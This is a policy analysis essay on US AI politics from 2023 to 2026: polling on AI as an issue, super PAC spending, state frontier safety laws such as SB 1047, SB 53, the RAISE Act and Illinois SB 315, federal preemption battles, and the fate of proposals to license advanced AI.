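Legislators can ignore a majority at little risk if its members vote on other issues. *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls AI policy a "total nonfactor" in the 2024 presidential election and adds that AI was missing from Gallup's latest list of voters' most important issues. When Gallup asked Americans in February 2026 to name the country's most important problem, 29 percent named some aspect of government and 20 percent named immigration, followed by the economy and inflation (*Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem*).

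AI nonetheless gained more importance in the year to January 2026 than any other issue, according to Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), though it still ranked 29th of 39. By late October, voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran, according to Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). On election day, about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy (PBS News' *AP Voter Poll*, 2026).

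After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their vote. AI came last, at 1 percent, according to the firm's founder, Brent Buchanan, quoted in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). If all of those voters had switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would have changed by 2 points, enough to decide only a very close race.

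CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) seems to contradict this, reporting that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. The results probably differ because voters were asked different questions. A voter can call data centres a major factor, along with prices, healthcare and Trump, and still name something else as what mattered most. CBS also asked about data centres, which people can see near where they live or travel, and opposition to them had been rising much faster than demand for federal rules.

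Polls that ask voters to rank issues may understate how much AI matters to them. Blue Rose argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat from a rigged system. In its March 2026 survey, 79 percent of respondents were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses due to AI, and 56 percent were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year. Someone with those fears might well name "the economy" as their top issue. Blue Rose also tested more than a thousand political videos and found that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. Candidates may therefore gain from talking about AI even though few voters rank it first.

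McGuire expects AI to be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election, as job losses affect voters personally. AI would have to rise from last place to first among voters' issues in two years. A sharp rise in unemployment could cause that, but voters would then be likely to demand help for workers, which is a different policy from licensing frontier models.

### What legislators think voters want

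Legislators may also misjudge opinion. No published study appears to have tested whether members of Congress know what their voters think about AI, but research on other subjects gives reason to doubt it. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) surveyed thousands of state legislative candidates and compared their guesses with actual opinion in their districts. Politicians in both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were, and Republicans were further off. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2019) found similar errors among senior congressional staff. The errors were larger in offices that relied more on business and conservative groups for information.

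If this holds for AI, members who hear mostly from companies may underestimate how many voters want limits. They should be learning, though, because the AI polls are public and some politicians changed their position during the 2026 campaign. Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic candidates, said at the *Newsweek* event Mills covered that Governors Greg Abbott, a Texas Republican, and Josh Shapiro, a Pennsylvania Democrat, had grown more sceptical of data centres as election day approached. Mamo took this as a sign of public pressure but had not seen either governor's private polling. Of the two, only Shapiro was re-elected.

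Republican leaders in Congress showed no sign of being under pressure. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes the situation in mid-September, just after prominent warnings from the AI industry. Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves and that America would lose its lead over China if it adopted a moratorium. Trump called the danger a "hoax". Several senators said their party had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at its weekly policy lunch, and John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no solution ready for a vote.

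Supporters of regulation were divided too. No bill had enough support to pass, and Democrats disagreed about preemption, which means overriding state laws with a federal standard. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed it if the federal standard was weak. People who disagree about preemption can give the same answer to a poll question about "more regulation", but legislators writing a bill have to decide whether it will override state laws.

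### Money on both sides

Campaign money is the usual explanation for Congress's inaction. In 2026, much of it came through super PACs. These committees can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't give to a candidate's campaign. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

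Most of this money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, set up Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Urwin (2026), in *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. Meta set up two super PACs to fight strict state rules.

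*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that Leading the Future followed the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 model of raising a huge fund, spending it against a few opponents, and rewarding friends in both parties. The spending is meant to frighten other politicians. A legislator who has watched a colleague lose after heavy attack advertising may decide not to pursue AI legislation, and no record of donations or votes would show that decision.

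Leading the Future targeted Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI safety, and was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's count from federal records is slightly lower, at $21.3 million for both sides, which is 42 percent of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Bores finished second in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

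The race was an ambiguous warning to other politicians. A well-known advocate of regulation lost, but the winner also supported AI safety, and nearly twice as much outside AI money was spent supporting the advocate as opposing them. One race with several candidates can't show how much the adverts mattered.

The networks then became more cautious. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge, who links this caution to public anger over data centres and jobs. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had used the nickname "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans either network backed in the closest races also lost, so Public First's support did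 not protect them in a bad year for their party.

Counts of wins and losses are a poor measure of what the money achieved. Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, claimed a success rate of about 92 percent, but it won only 10 of 18 competitive races, along with all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Crypto and AI groups together had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*), but crypto supplied about $170 million of their $250 million, so their combined record is weak evidence about AI money alone.

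Election spending can't be the main reason Congress has not passed a federal law. Congress had already let the 2023 proposals lapse before Leading the Future was formed in August 2025. Lobbying began earlier and may have mattered more. Election spending may also frighten legislators less from now on. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million, and in October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

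### The November election and the veto

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. Anger over data centres helped them in key races, according to Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026). But exit polls suggest that other causes mattered more. Voters cared most about economic issues and strongly preferred the Democrats on them (Knox, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, 2026), and most seemed exhausted and exasperated by Trump (PBS News, *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*, 2026).

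CBS found that most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats. But Democrats were already more critical of AI, so many of these opponents would have voted the same way anyway. Most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area, yet Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their own party. In an April Fox News poll, voters favoured Democrats to handle AI by 51 to 46 percent, which was within the margin of error, so neither party had a clear advantage on the issue. AI may have tipped a close contest such as South Carolina's, but it is unlikely to have decided who controls Congress.

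Voters had far more effect where they could decide directly. Opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures against development and rejected 13 that would have supported it. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. No committee chair or filibuster could block these measures. However, the contests took place where people were already arguing about data centres, and they concerned effects on local electricity and water, so they are poor evidence of how a national vote on frontier models would go. They do suggest that opinion on AI can turn into policy quickly when there is only one veto point.

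At the federal level, attention has moved to the president's veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) writes that members of the new Congress want heavy regulation, but their bills must survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Londono welcomes this as an opportunity to pass a modest law.

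A hypothetical example shows how much the veto could matter. Suppose a licensing bill has a 50 percent chance of getting 60 votes in the Senate and a 20 percent chance of being signed, whichever party leads Congress. Suppose also that under Republican leaders it has a 30 percent chance at each of four other points: committee and floor in the House, committee in the Senate, and agreement on a common text. If Democratic leaders raised each of those four chances to 90 percent, the bill's overall chance would rise about eightyfold, from under 0.1 percent to 6.6 percent. If the president's mind then changed and the chance of a signature rose to 60 percent, the overall chance would triple to about 20 percent.

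Besides avoiding a veto, Democrats still need Republican votes to end a filibuster in the Senate, and they have to settle their own dispute over preemption. But Trump's position can change. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, yet by December the White House was telling frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. Congress can also make AI rules harder to veto by putting them into a bill the president needs, such as the annual defence bill. Democrats could try this with safety testing, which most voters support. Republican leaders have already tried it with preemption, despite opposition from most voters.

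## What do bills, votes and vetoes show?

Legislative records show what officeholders did, but bill counts, sponsor lists, roll-call votes and signed laws can give conflicting evidence about the political feasibility of the same policy in the same year.

### Counting bills and laws

State legislators introduced fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* by MultiState, a firm that tracks state lawmaking. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 634 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. By the middle of 2026, that year's total had passed 1,500, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, a group that represents startups. The number of new laws grew much less, and only three of them set safety rules for developers of frontier models.

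| Year | State AI bills introduced | State AI laws enacted | State frontier safety laws | Federal frontier safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | under 200 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 634 | 99–131 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 144–159 | 2 | 0 |
| 2026 | over 1,500 | 109 by 1 July | 1 | 0 |

The ranges come from trackers that define an AI law differently. For 2025, MultiState counted 144 laws, Stanford HAI counted 150, and *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) counted 159. Stanford HAI includes a law only if its final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", so it would miss a deepfake law without that phrase.

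As with polls, comparisons across years are reliable only within one series. The number of laws grew by 45 percent from 2024 to 2025 in MultiState's count. In Stanford HAI's count, it grew by 15 percent, if the 150 for 2025 is compared with the 131 for 2024 in its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). Combining MultiState's figure for 2024 with Babwah Brennen's for 2025 would give a rise of 61 percent, which no tracker found.

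The number of AI bills introduced can also rise while the number enacted falls. States enacted 16 percent of the AI bills that MultiState counted in 2024 and 12 percent of those it counted in 2025. In 2026 legislators introduced more bills than ever, but by 1 July they had enacted 109 AI laws, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states with at least one new AI law fell from 39 to 29.

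A bill count also doesn't distinguish between bills that restrict AI and bills that protect it. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which limits the government's power to restrict people's use of computing, counts as one AI law, as does California's frontier safety law. The most common subject of state AI bills in 2025 was governments' own use of AI, with 223 bills, according to the University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025*. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which keeps the most widely quoted tracker, has a narrower count of bills aimed at the private sector. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) reports that this count rose from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025.

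People who want fewer AI laws also cite the large bill counts. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, cited 1,200 state bills as evidence that the fifty states were all taking different approaches. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) replied that only 136 of the 2025 bills had become law when its source counted them, and only 26 of those directly regulated AI companies.

Congress has passed far fewer AI laws than the states. Stanford HAI counts 25 federal laws from 2016 to 2025, compared with 62 in California alone. None of the federal laws sets safety rules for frontier models. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to share intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let victims of AI-generated intimate images sue, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).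 Congress can therefore pass AI laws when almost nobody wants to defend the conduct they target, but this is little evidence of whether it would restrict the largest AI companies.

### Hearings and sponsors

The number of witnesses at hearings on AI measures attention to the subject, not support for regulation. Stanford HAI found that the number at congressional hearings rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023, the year of the first licensing proposal. In 2025 it was still 102, although federal policy had turned towards deregulation. Industry's share of witnesses rose from 13 percent in the Congress of 2017–18 to 37 percent in the one that began in 2025, while government's share fell from 35 to 10 percent. Counts of how often legislators mention AI have the same weakness as witness counts, since a speech praising data centres adds as much to the total as one calling for a ban.

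Sponsors from both parties are better evidence, but the parties can agree on a policy even when few laws have them. Babwah Brennen found that the share of enacted state AI laws with sponsors from both parties barely changed, from 32 percent in 2025 to 31 percent in the first half of 2026. But support for laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, spread across party lines. Only two states, both under Democratic control, passed such laws in 2025, while six Democratic states and eight Republican ones did so in 2026. A party that holds both chambers and the governor's office doesn't need sponsors from the other side, so the two parties can come to agree on a policy without sponsoring the same bills.

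Neither party can usually pass a bill alone in Congress, so cross-party sponsors matter more there, but they still can't force a vote. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed their federal safety evaluations in September 2025. A year later, after a summer of alarming incidents involving AI agents, they were still pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

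### Four frontier safety bills

The states offer a better test, because four frontier safety bills have reached a governor. Three became law, and comparing their texts with the failed bill shows what changed.

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the first of these bills, California's SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

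Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, supported the bill, as did Elon Musk. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, and so did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. Wiener made concessions in August 2024, removing a proposed state agency and criminal penalties for false statements, and narrowing the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for several of these changes, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

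The state Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. When the amended bill came back in late August, nine senators voted against it, even though it was weaker. The Assembly approved it by about three to one. Early votes are often more lopsided than later ones because members expect the other chamber to make changes and opponents have not yet campaigned hard. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting that it regulated models by their size whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. An override would have required two-thirds of all members in each chamber, and fewer Assembly members than that had voted for the bill.

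Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53. Newsom had commissioned a report from AI experts, which recommended transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers, and the new bill followed that advice. Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Employees who report dangers have legal protection. SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's ban on risky releases and its shutdown requirement. During the summer, Wiener added a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030, but he removed it before the final votes.

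Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Technology trade groups opposed it, and OpenAI urged Newsom to let companies meet California's requirements by following federal or European rules. Eight senators opposed the bill on the final Senate vote, one fewer than had opposed SB 1047. Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The vote was 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. Bores, who lost the congressional primary a year later, wrote the bill with the state senator Andrew Gounardes. It too would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies' trade groups and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to amend it the following year. New York governors commonly use this arrangement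 to rewrite a bill without vetoing it. The amendment, which Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists as S 8828, dropped the release ban, cut the fines by 90% and brought the rest close to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the compromise.

In July 2026 Illinois became the third state with such a law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its definitions, thresholds and structure as close copies of those in the California and New York laws. But Illinois put annual outside audits back in. According to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill in the legislature. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audits because no national standards exist for auditors to apply. The only votes against the bill came from five Republican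 senators.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act as passed (June 2025) | RAISE Act as amended (2026) | Illinois SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audits | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
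| Required ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of the cost of training compute | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | 30% of the cost of training compute | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million | $3 million |

The enacted laws are weaker than SB 1047, with much smaller fines. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation. The three laws in force or due to take effect allow at most $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest developer they fully cover.

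### Did the measure become feasible, or just weaker?

Frontier regulation failed in 2024, succeeded twice in 2025 and succeeded again in 2026. The texts suggest that California and New York adopted a different and milder measure than the one that failed, so the outcomes alone may overstate how quickly feasibility rose.

The milder-measure reading is right for the core of SB 1047, since no state has banned the release of dangerous frontier models or required developers to be able to shut them down. Legislatures passed a release ban twice, by wide margins, but Democratic governors kept it out of law both times, 15 months apart. In California, the final Senate votes on the strong bill and the weak one were nearly the same, so anyone who tracked only roll calls would have concluded that the two had about the same chance of becoming law. The governor made the difference. Companies that lose in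 a legislature of more than a hundred members can still block a bill by persuading the governor.

It is harder to say whether the transparency rules themselves became more feasible. No governor received a bill limited to transparency in 2024, so nobody knows whether Newsom would have signed one. A change in feasibility is clear only when the same text is proposed at two different times, and supporters who have just lost rarely propose the same text again. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and later supported the Illinois law, but this may be because the Illinois law was milder, not because the company changed its mind.

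Following a single provision across several bills avoids part of this problem. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits. In 2025 Wiener dropped them to get SB 53 passed, even though they would not have started for more than four years. In 2026 Illinois enacted them with almost no opposition, to begin in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Audits became more politically feasible, though some of the change may come from the different state and governor. They also became less demanding. Under SB 1047, auditors would have checked a developer against legal duties that included taking reasonable care to prevent catastrophe. In Illinois they will check mainly whether a developer follows its own published plan. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the Illinois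 bill, told Dougherty that a company could follow its plan exactly and still release something risky.

The first law also made the later ones easier to comply with. A developer that has published a safety plan for California can publish the same plan for New York and Illinois with little extra work, and it would much rather have three matching laws than three different ones. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told Illinois senators in April 2026 that the three states could help create "a de facto national direction of travel". Lawmakers estimate that the three states together account for about 40 percent of the American AI market. The near-unanimous vote in Illinois therefore partly reflects how little the bill added to what companies already had to do, and it would be a poor guide to how a release ban would fare there.

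Few other states have followed. Babwah Brennen notes that a handful introduced similar bills in 2026, but apart from Illinois only Connecticut enacted any part of the model, and it took only the whistleblower protections. Democrats control California, New York and Illinois, so the spread of these laws so far is weak evidence about Republican states, even though Republicans in the Illinois legislature mostly voted yes.

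Legislatures can also weaken a law after enacting it. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024, covering decisions such as hiring and housing. In 2025 its legislators postponed the main deadlines to mid-2026, and in 2026 they cut the law back heavily before its main duties had applied. A tracker would record one AI law in 2024 and perhaps another in 2026, even though the second largely undid the first. Something similar could happen to the Illinois audits in the year and a half between signing and their start date.

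### The 99–1 vote

The fight over preemption, an attempt to block AI regulation rather than pass it, is another test of political support for regulation. If that support had collapsed in 2025, as the mood in Washington suggested, Congress should have had little trouble stopping the states from imposing limits on AI.

In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a clause barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The clause was on pages 278 and 279 of a bill about a thousand pages long. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the clause was there and would have voted no if she had.

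The Senate version tied the ban to federal broadband money, so states that wanted a share of a new fund would have to refrain from regulating AI. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the effort. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who worried about protections for children and musicians, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. In the early hours of 1 July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to adopt Blackburn's amendment removing the ban. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

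That result is consistent with anywhere from 4 to 52 Republicans sincerely opposing the ban, although advocates of regulation have quoted it ever since as proof that almost the whole Senate opposes preemption. Democrats and the independents who sit with them held 47 seats, so if all of them opposed the ban, 4 Republicans were enough to remove it. Once those 4 had decided, the other 49 could not change the outcome, and voting to keep the ban would have given their future opponents an easy line of attack without saving it. Even Cruz, who had championed the provision, voted to delete it.

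Among the senators who sincerely opposed the ban, some disliked Washington overriding the states on any subject, some wanted to protect particular state laws, and some objected that the ban included no federal rules to replace state laws. This last group could well support preemption that came with federal rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a similar position in 2025, calling the ten-year ban "too blunt" while urging Congress to require companies to disclose how they test powerful models, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

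Blackburn was also in that group. In March 2026, less than nine months after leading the fight against the ban, Blackburn published a draft bill to create "one federal rulebook for AI" and write Trump's policy on state laws into statute. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the draft also included a duty of care for AI developers and safeguards for children who use chatbots. Blackburn's votes and bills are consistent if the objection in 2025 was to the terms of preemption. We can't tell from the 99–1 count how many other senators had the same objection.

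### Preemption after the vote

Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025, when House Republican leaders looked for a way to attach it to the annual defence bill. They gave up in early December because too many members of both parties objected. The attempt never reached a roll call, so it does not appear in voting records. It is arguably better evidence of preemption's political feasibility than the 99–1 vote, because leaders who wanted the measure, and whose job includes counting votes, judged that it would endanger a bill they had to pass.

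Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. The order also threatened states' shares of a $42.5 billion broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. It left alone state laws on child safety, data centres and the state's own purchases of AI. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Broadband Breakfast reported that the effort had stalled in the courts by June 2026.

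Trump's order may still have discouraged some legislators. After it, the number of states passing AI laws fell from 39 to 29 by the middle of the year, and many of the laws that did pass concerned children and data centres, two of the subjects the order exempted. However, Babwah Brennen found no clear sign that the threat to broadband money was the reason. By July, 61 percent of states under full Republican control had passed an AI law, compared with 69 percent of those under full Democratic control. States without a new law had more broadband money at stake on average, $921 million against $742 million, but that difference would reverse once California passed a law, as expected. Child safety and data centres would also have attracted attention without the exemptions. California, New York and Illinois all continued with frontier safety legislation, which the order did not exempt.

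In March 2026 the White House published a national policy framework that again asked Congress to override state laws. According to McGuire, the only new federal rules it proposed were narrow, mainly to protect children. Democratic senators Chris Murphy and Brian Schatz responded with a bill to cancel the December order, according to the Office of Senator Chris Murphy's *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump’s State AI Law Moratorium*. Neither proposal had the votes to pass, and both are better understood as statements of position.

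The terms on which politicians offered preemption also changed. In May 2025 the House voted to preempt state AI laws for ten years, with no federal safety rules in return. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan's draft would preempt only state laws on AI development, for three years, in return for federal requirements on frontier models. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far, but still argued that Congress should pass something similar with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

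By September, Senate negotiators were considering requiring AI companies to reduce known major risks, with a role for federal courts (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The government would also gain the power to block unsafe models, and federal law would still preempt state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). About 16 months earlier, supporters of preemption had not been prepared to concede anything in return for it. They were now prepared to accept a federal veto over new models, a change that no vote or bill count recorded.

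Opponents raised their demands as well. On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for binding federal standards that states could exceed. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), one of the signatories, published the letter. The Senate draft would have barred states from going beyond the federal standards, which matters to a state that wants annual audits or, one day, a release ban.

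All three federal bills pending in early December set a floor, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The bills show a shift in what some legislators will propose, but none has had a vote. Some of the shift also comes from a change in who is writing the bills, since four of the five sponsors that Hashim and colleagues name are Democrats, writing a month after an election that gave their party control of the next Congress.

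Trahan's proposals allow a cleaner comparison, because they come from the same legislator, on the same subject, six months apart. In June, Trahan and Obernolte, a Republican, proposed three years of preemption. In July, the printed text of the FRONTIER Act listed Obernolte as the member introducing it. The revised version, which Trahan now leads, doesn't preempt stronger state laws and has no Republican sponsor. The public record doesn't show whether Obernolte left because the preemption was dropped. If so, dropping it lost the bill the kind of support it would need to get 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

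Illinois barred its cities and counties from regulating AI without much argument. The ban is part of the state's frontier AI law, which sponsors defended as a response to federal inaction.

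## What became of proposals to license advanced AI?

Sam Altman gave the best-known endorsement of licensing on 16 May 2023, at a hearing of a Senate subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired. Altman proposed a new federal agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. Outside experts would also audit the models. He asked senators not to burden smaller companies and open-source projects. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, preferred regulating particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

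In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, set out the idea in a one-page framework, which moved licensing from "discussed" to "proposed by an officeholder". Companies would need a licence from an independent oversight body for sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable, and for AI with high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules.

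### What stopped it

Critics said licensing would protect the companies that were already ahead. Preparing an application costs a large firm and a small one about the same, and a newcomer has to pay before it earns revenue. Microsoft and OpenAI supported licensing, which made critics more suspicious. Altman's threshold would spare most startups, but not a well-funded newcomer trying to catch up.

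Open models raised a different problem because their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can run or modify a copy. An agency can order a company to switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. It would have to judge open models more strictly before release, or accept that it could never revoke their licences. Some defenders of open models opposed licensing, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

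The federal government also had no office for testing frontier models when Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework. The Commerce Department announced one that November, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but doubts about its capacity remain. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a later OpenAI proposal, points out that compulsory testing will be effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release.

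Finally, opponents argued that American companies would fall behind China while they waited for permission. How far they would fall behind depends on how long approval takes. A one-month review delays each release by a month, though the developer can work on its next model in the meantime, but a review with no deadline could delay it much longer.

The sponsors of another Senate bill from before 2025, on extreme risks from AI, tried to address two of these objections in the bill's text. The version on GovInfo, the government's publishing site, would have Congress declare that American industry must be able to keep an advantage over foreign adversaries and that new requirements should not shut out new entrants.

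The 2023 framework never reached a vote, so nobody can say which objection mattered most. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Schumer published a roadmap for AI. It called for $32 billion a year in research spending but did not propose licensing, and it left open when testing before release should be compulsory.

Altman reversed his position before the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, asked how harmful it would be for America to adopt a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval, and Altman said it would be disastrous. Cruz's wording invited that answer, and Altman might have responded more mildly to a question about a lighter system. Still, his own proposal two years earlier had centered on approval by a government agency. Two weeks after the hearing, the House passed the ten-year ban on state AI laws.

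### A bill at the low point

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their evaluation bill less than five months after Altman's reversal. Under the bill, the Energy Department would have 90 days from enactment to set up a testing programme for the most powerful models. Developers who refused to comply would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The maximum penalty under California's law is $1 million per violation.

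The bill would make testing compulsory but leave licensing for later. Its stated purpose was to give Congress data and insights for overseeing AI, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Within 360 days, the department would also have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight. Congress.wiki lists licensing requirements, standards and certification among the things this plan would cover. MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, notes in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that even nationalisation was an option.

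The bill was more detailed than the 2023 framework but required less. It replaced the licence with a test and postponed the decision on licensing until the government had test results. This was a sensible answer to the complaint that no agency knew how to judge these models, but it made no difference to the bill's progress. On 29 September 2025 the Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, chaired by Cruz.

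### Trump's order of June 2026

The executive branch acted before Congress did. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the administration dismissed the national security risks of AI for months, then changed course after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, in April 2026. In May, large technology companies agreed to share models with the government for national security reasons (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*).

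Trump considered an executive order on AI safety that spring and backed away from it, but he signed one on 2 June. According to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, the order asks companies to let the government examine new frontier models for up to 30 days before wider release. Companies and officials would also choose "trusted partners" to get early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. The order set up a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI uncovers.

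All of this was voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes that clause and lists the events that followed.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Export controls restrict the technology that foreigners can obtain, and a company can hardly guarantee that no foreigner will use a public chatbot. When OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 two weeks later, it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested the limited release. Altman called it "bad news". On 8 July Axios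 reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

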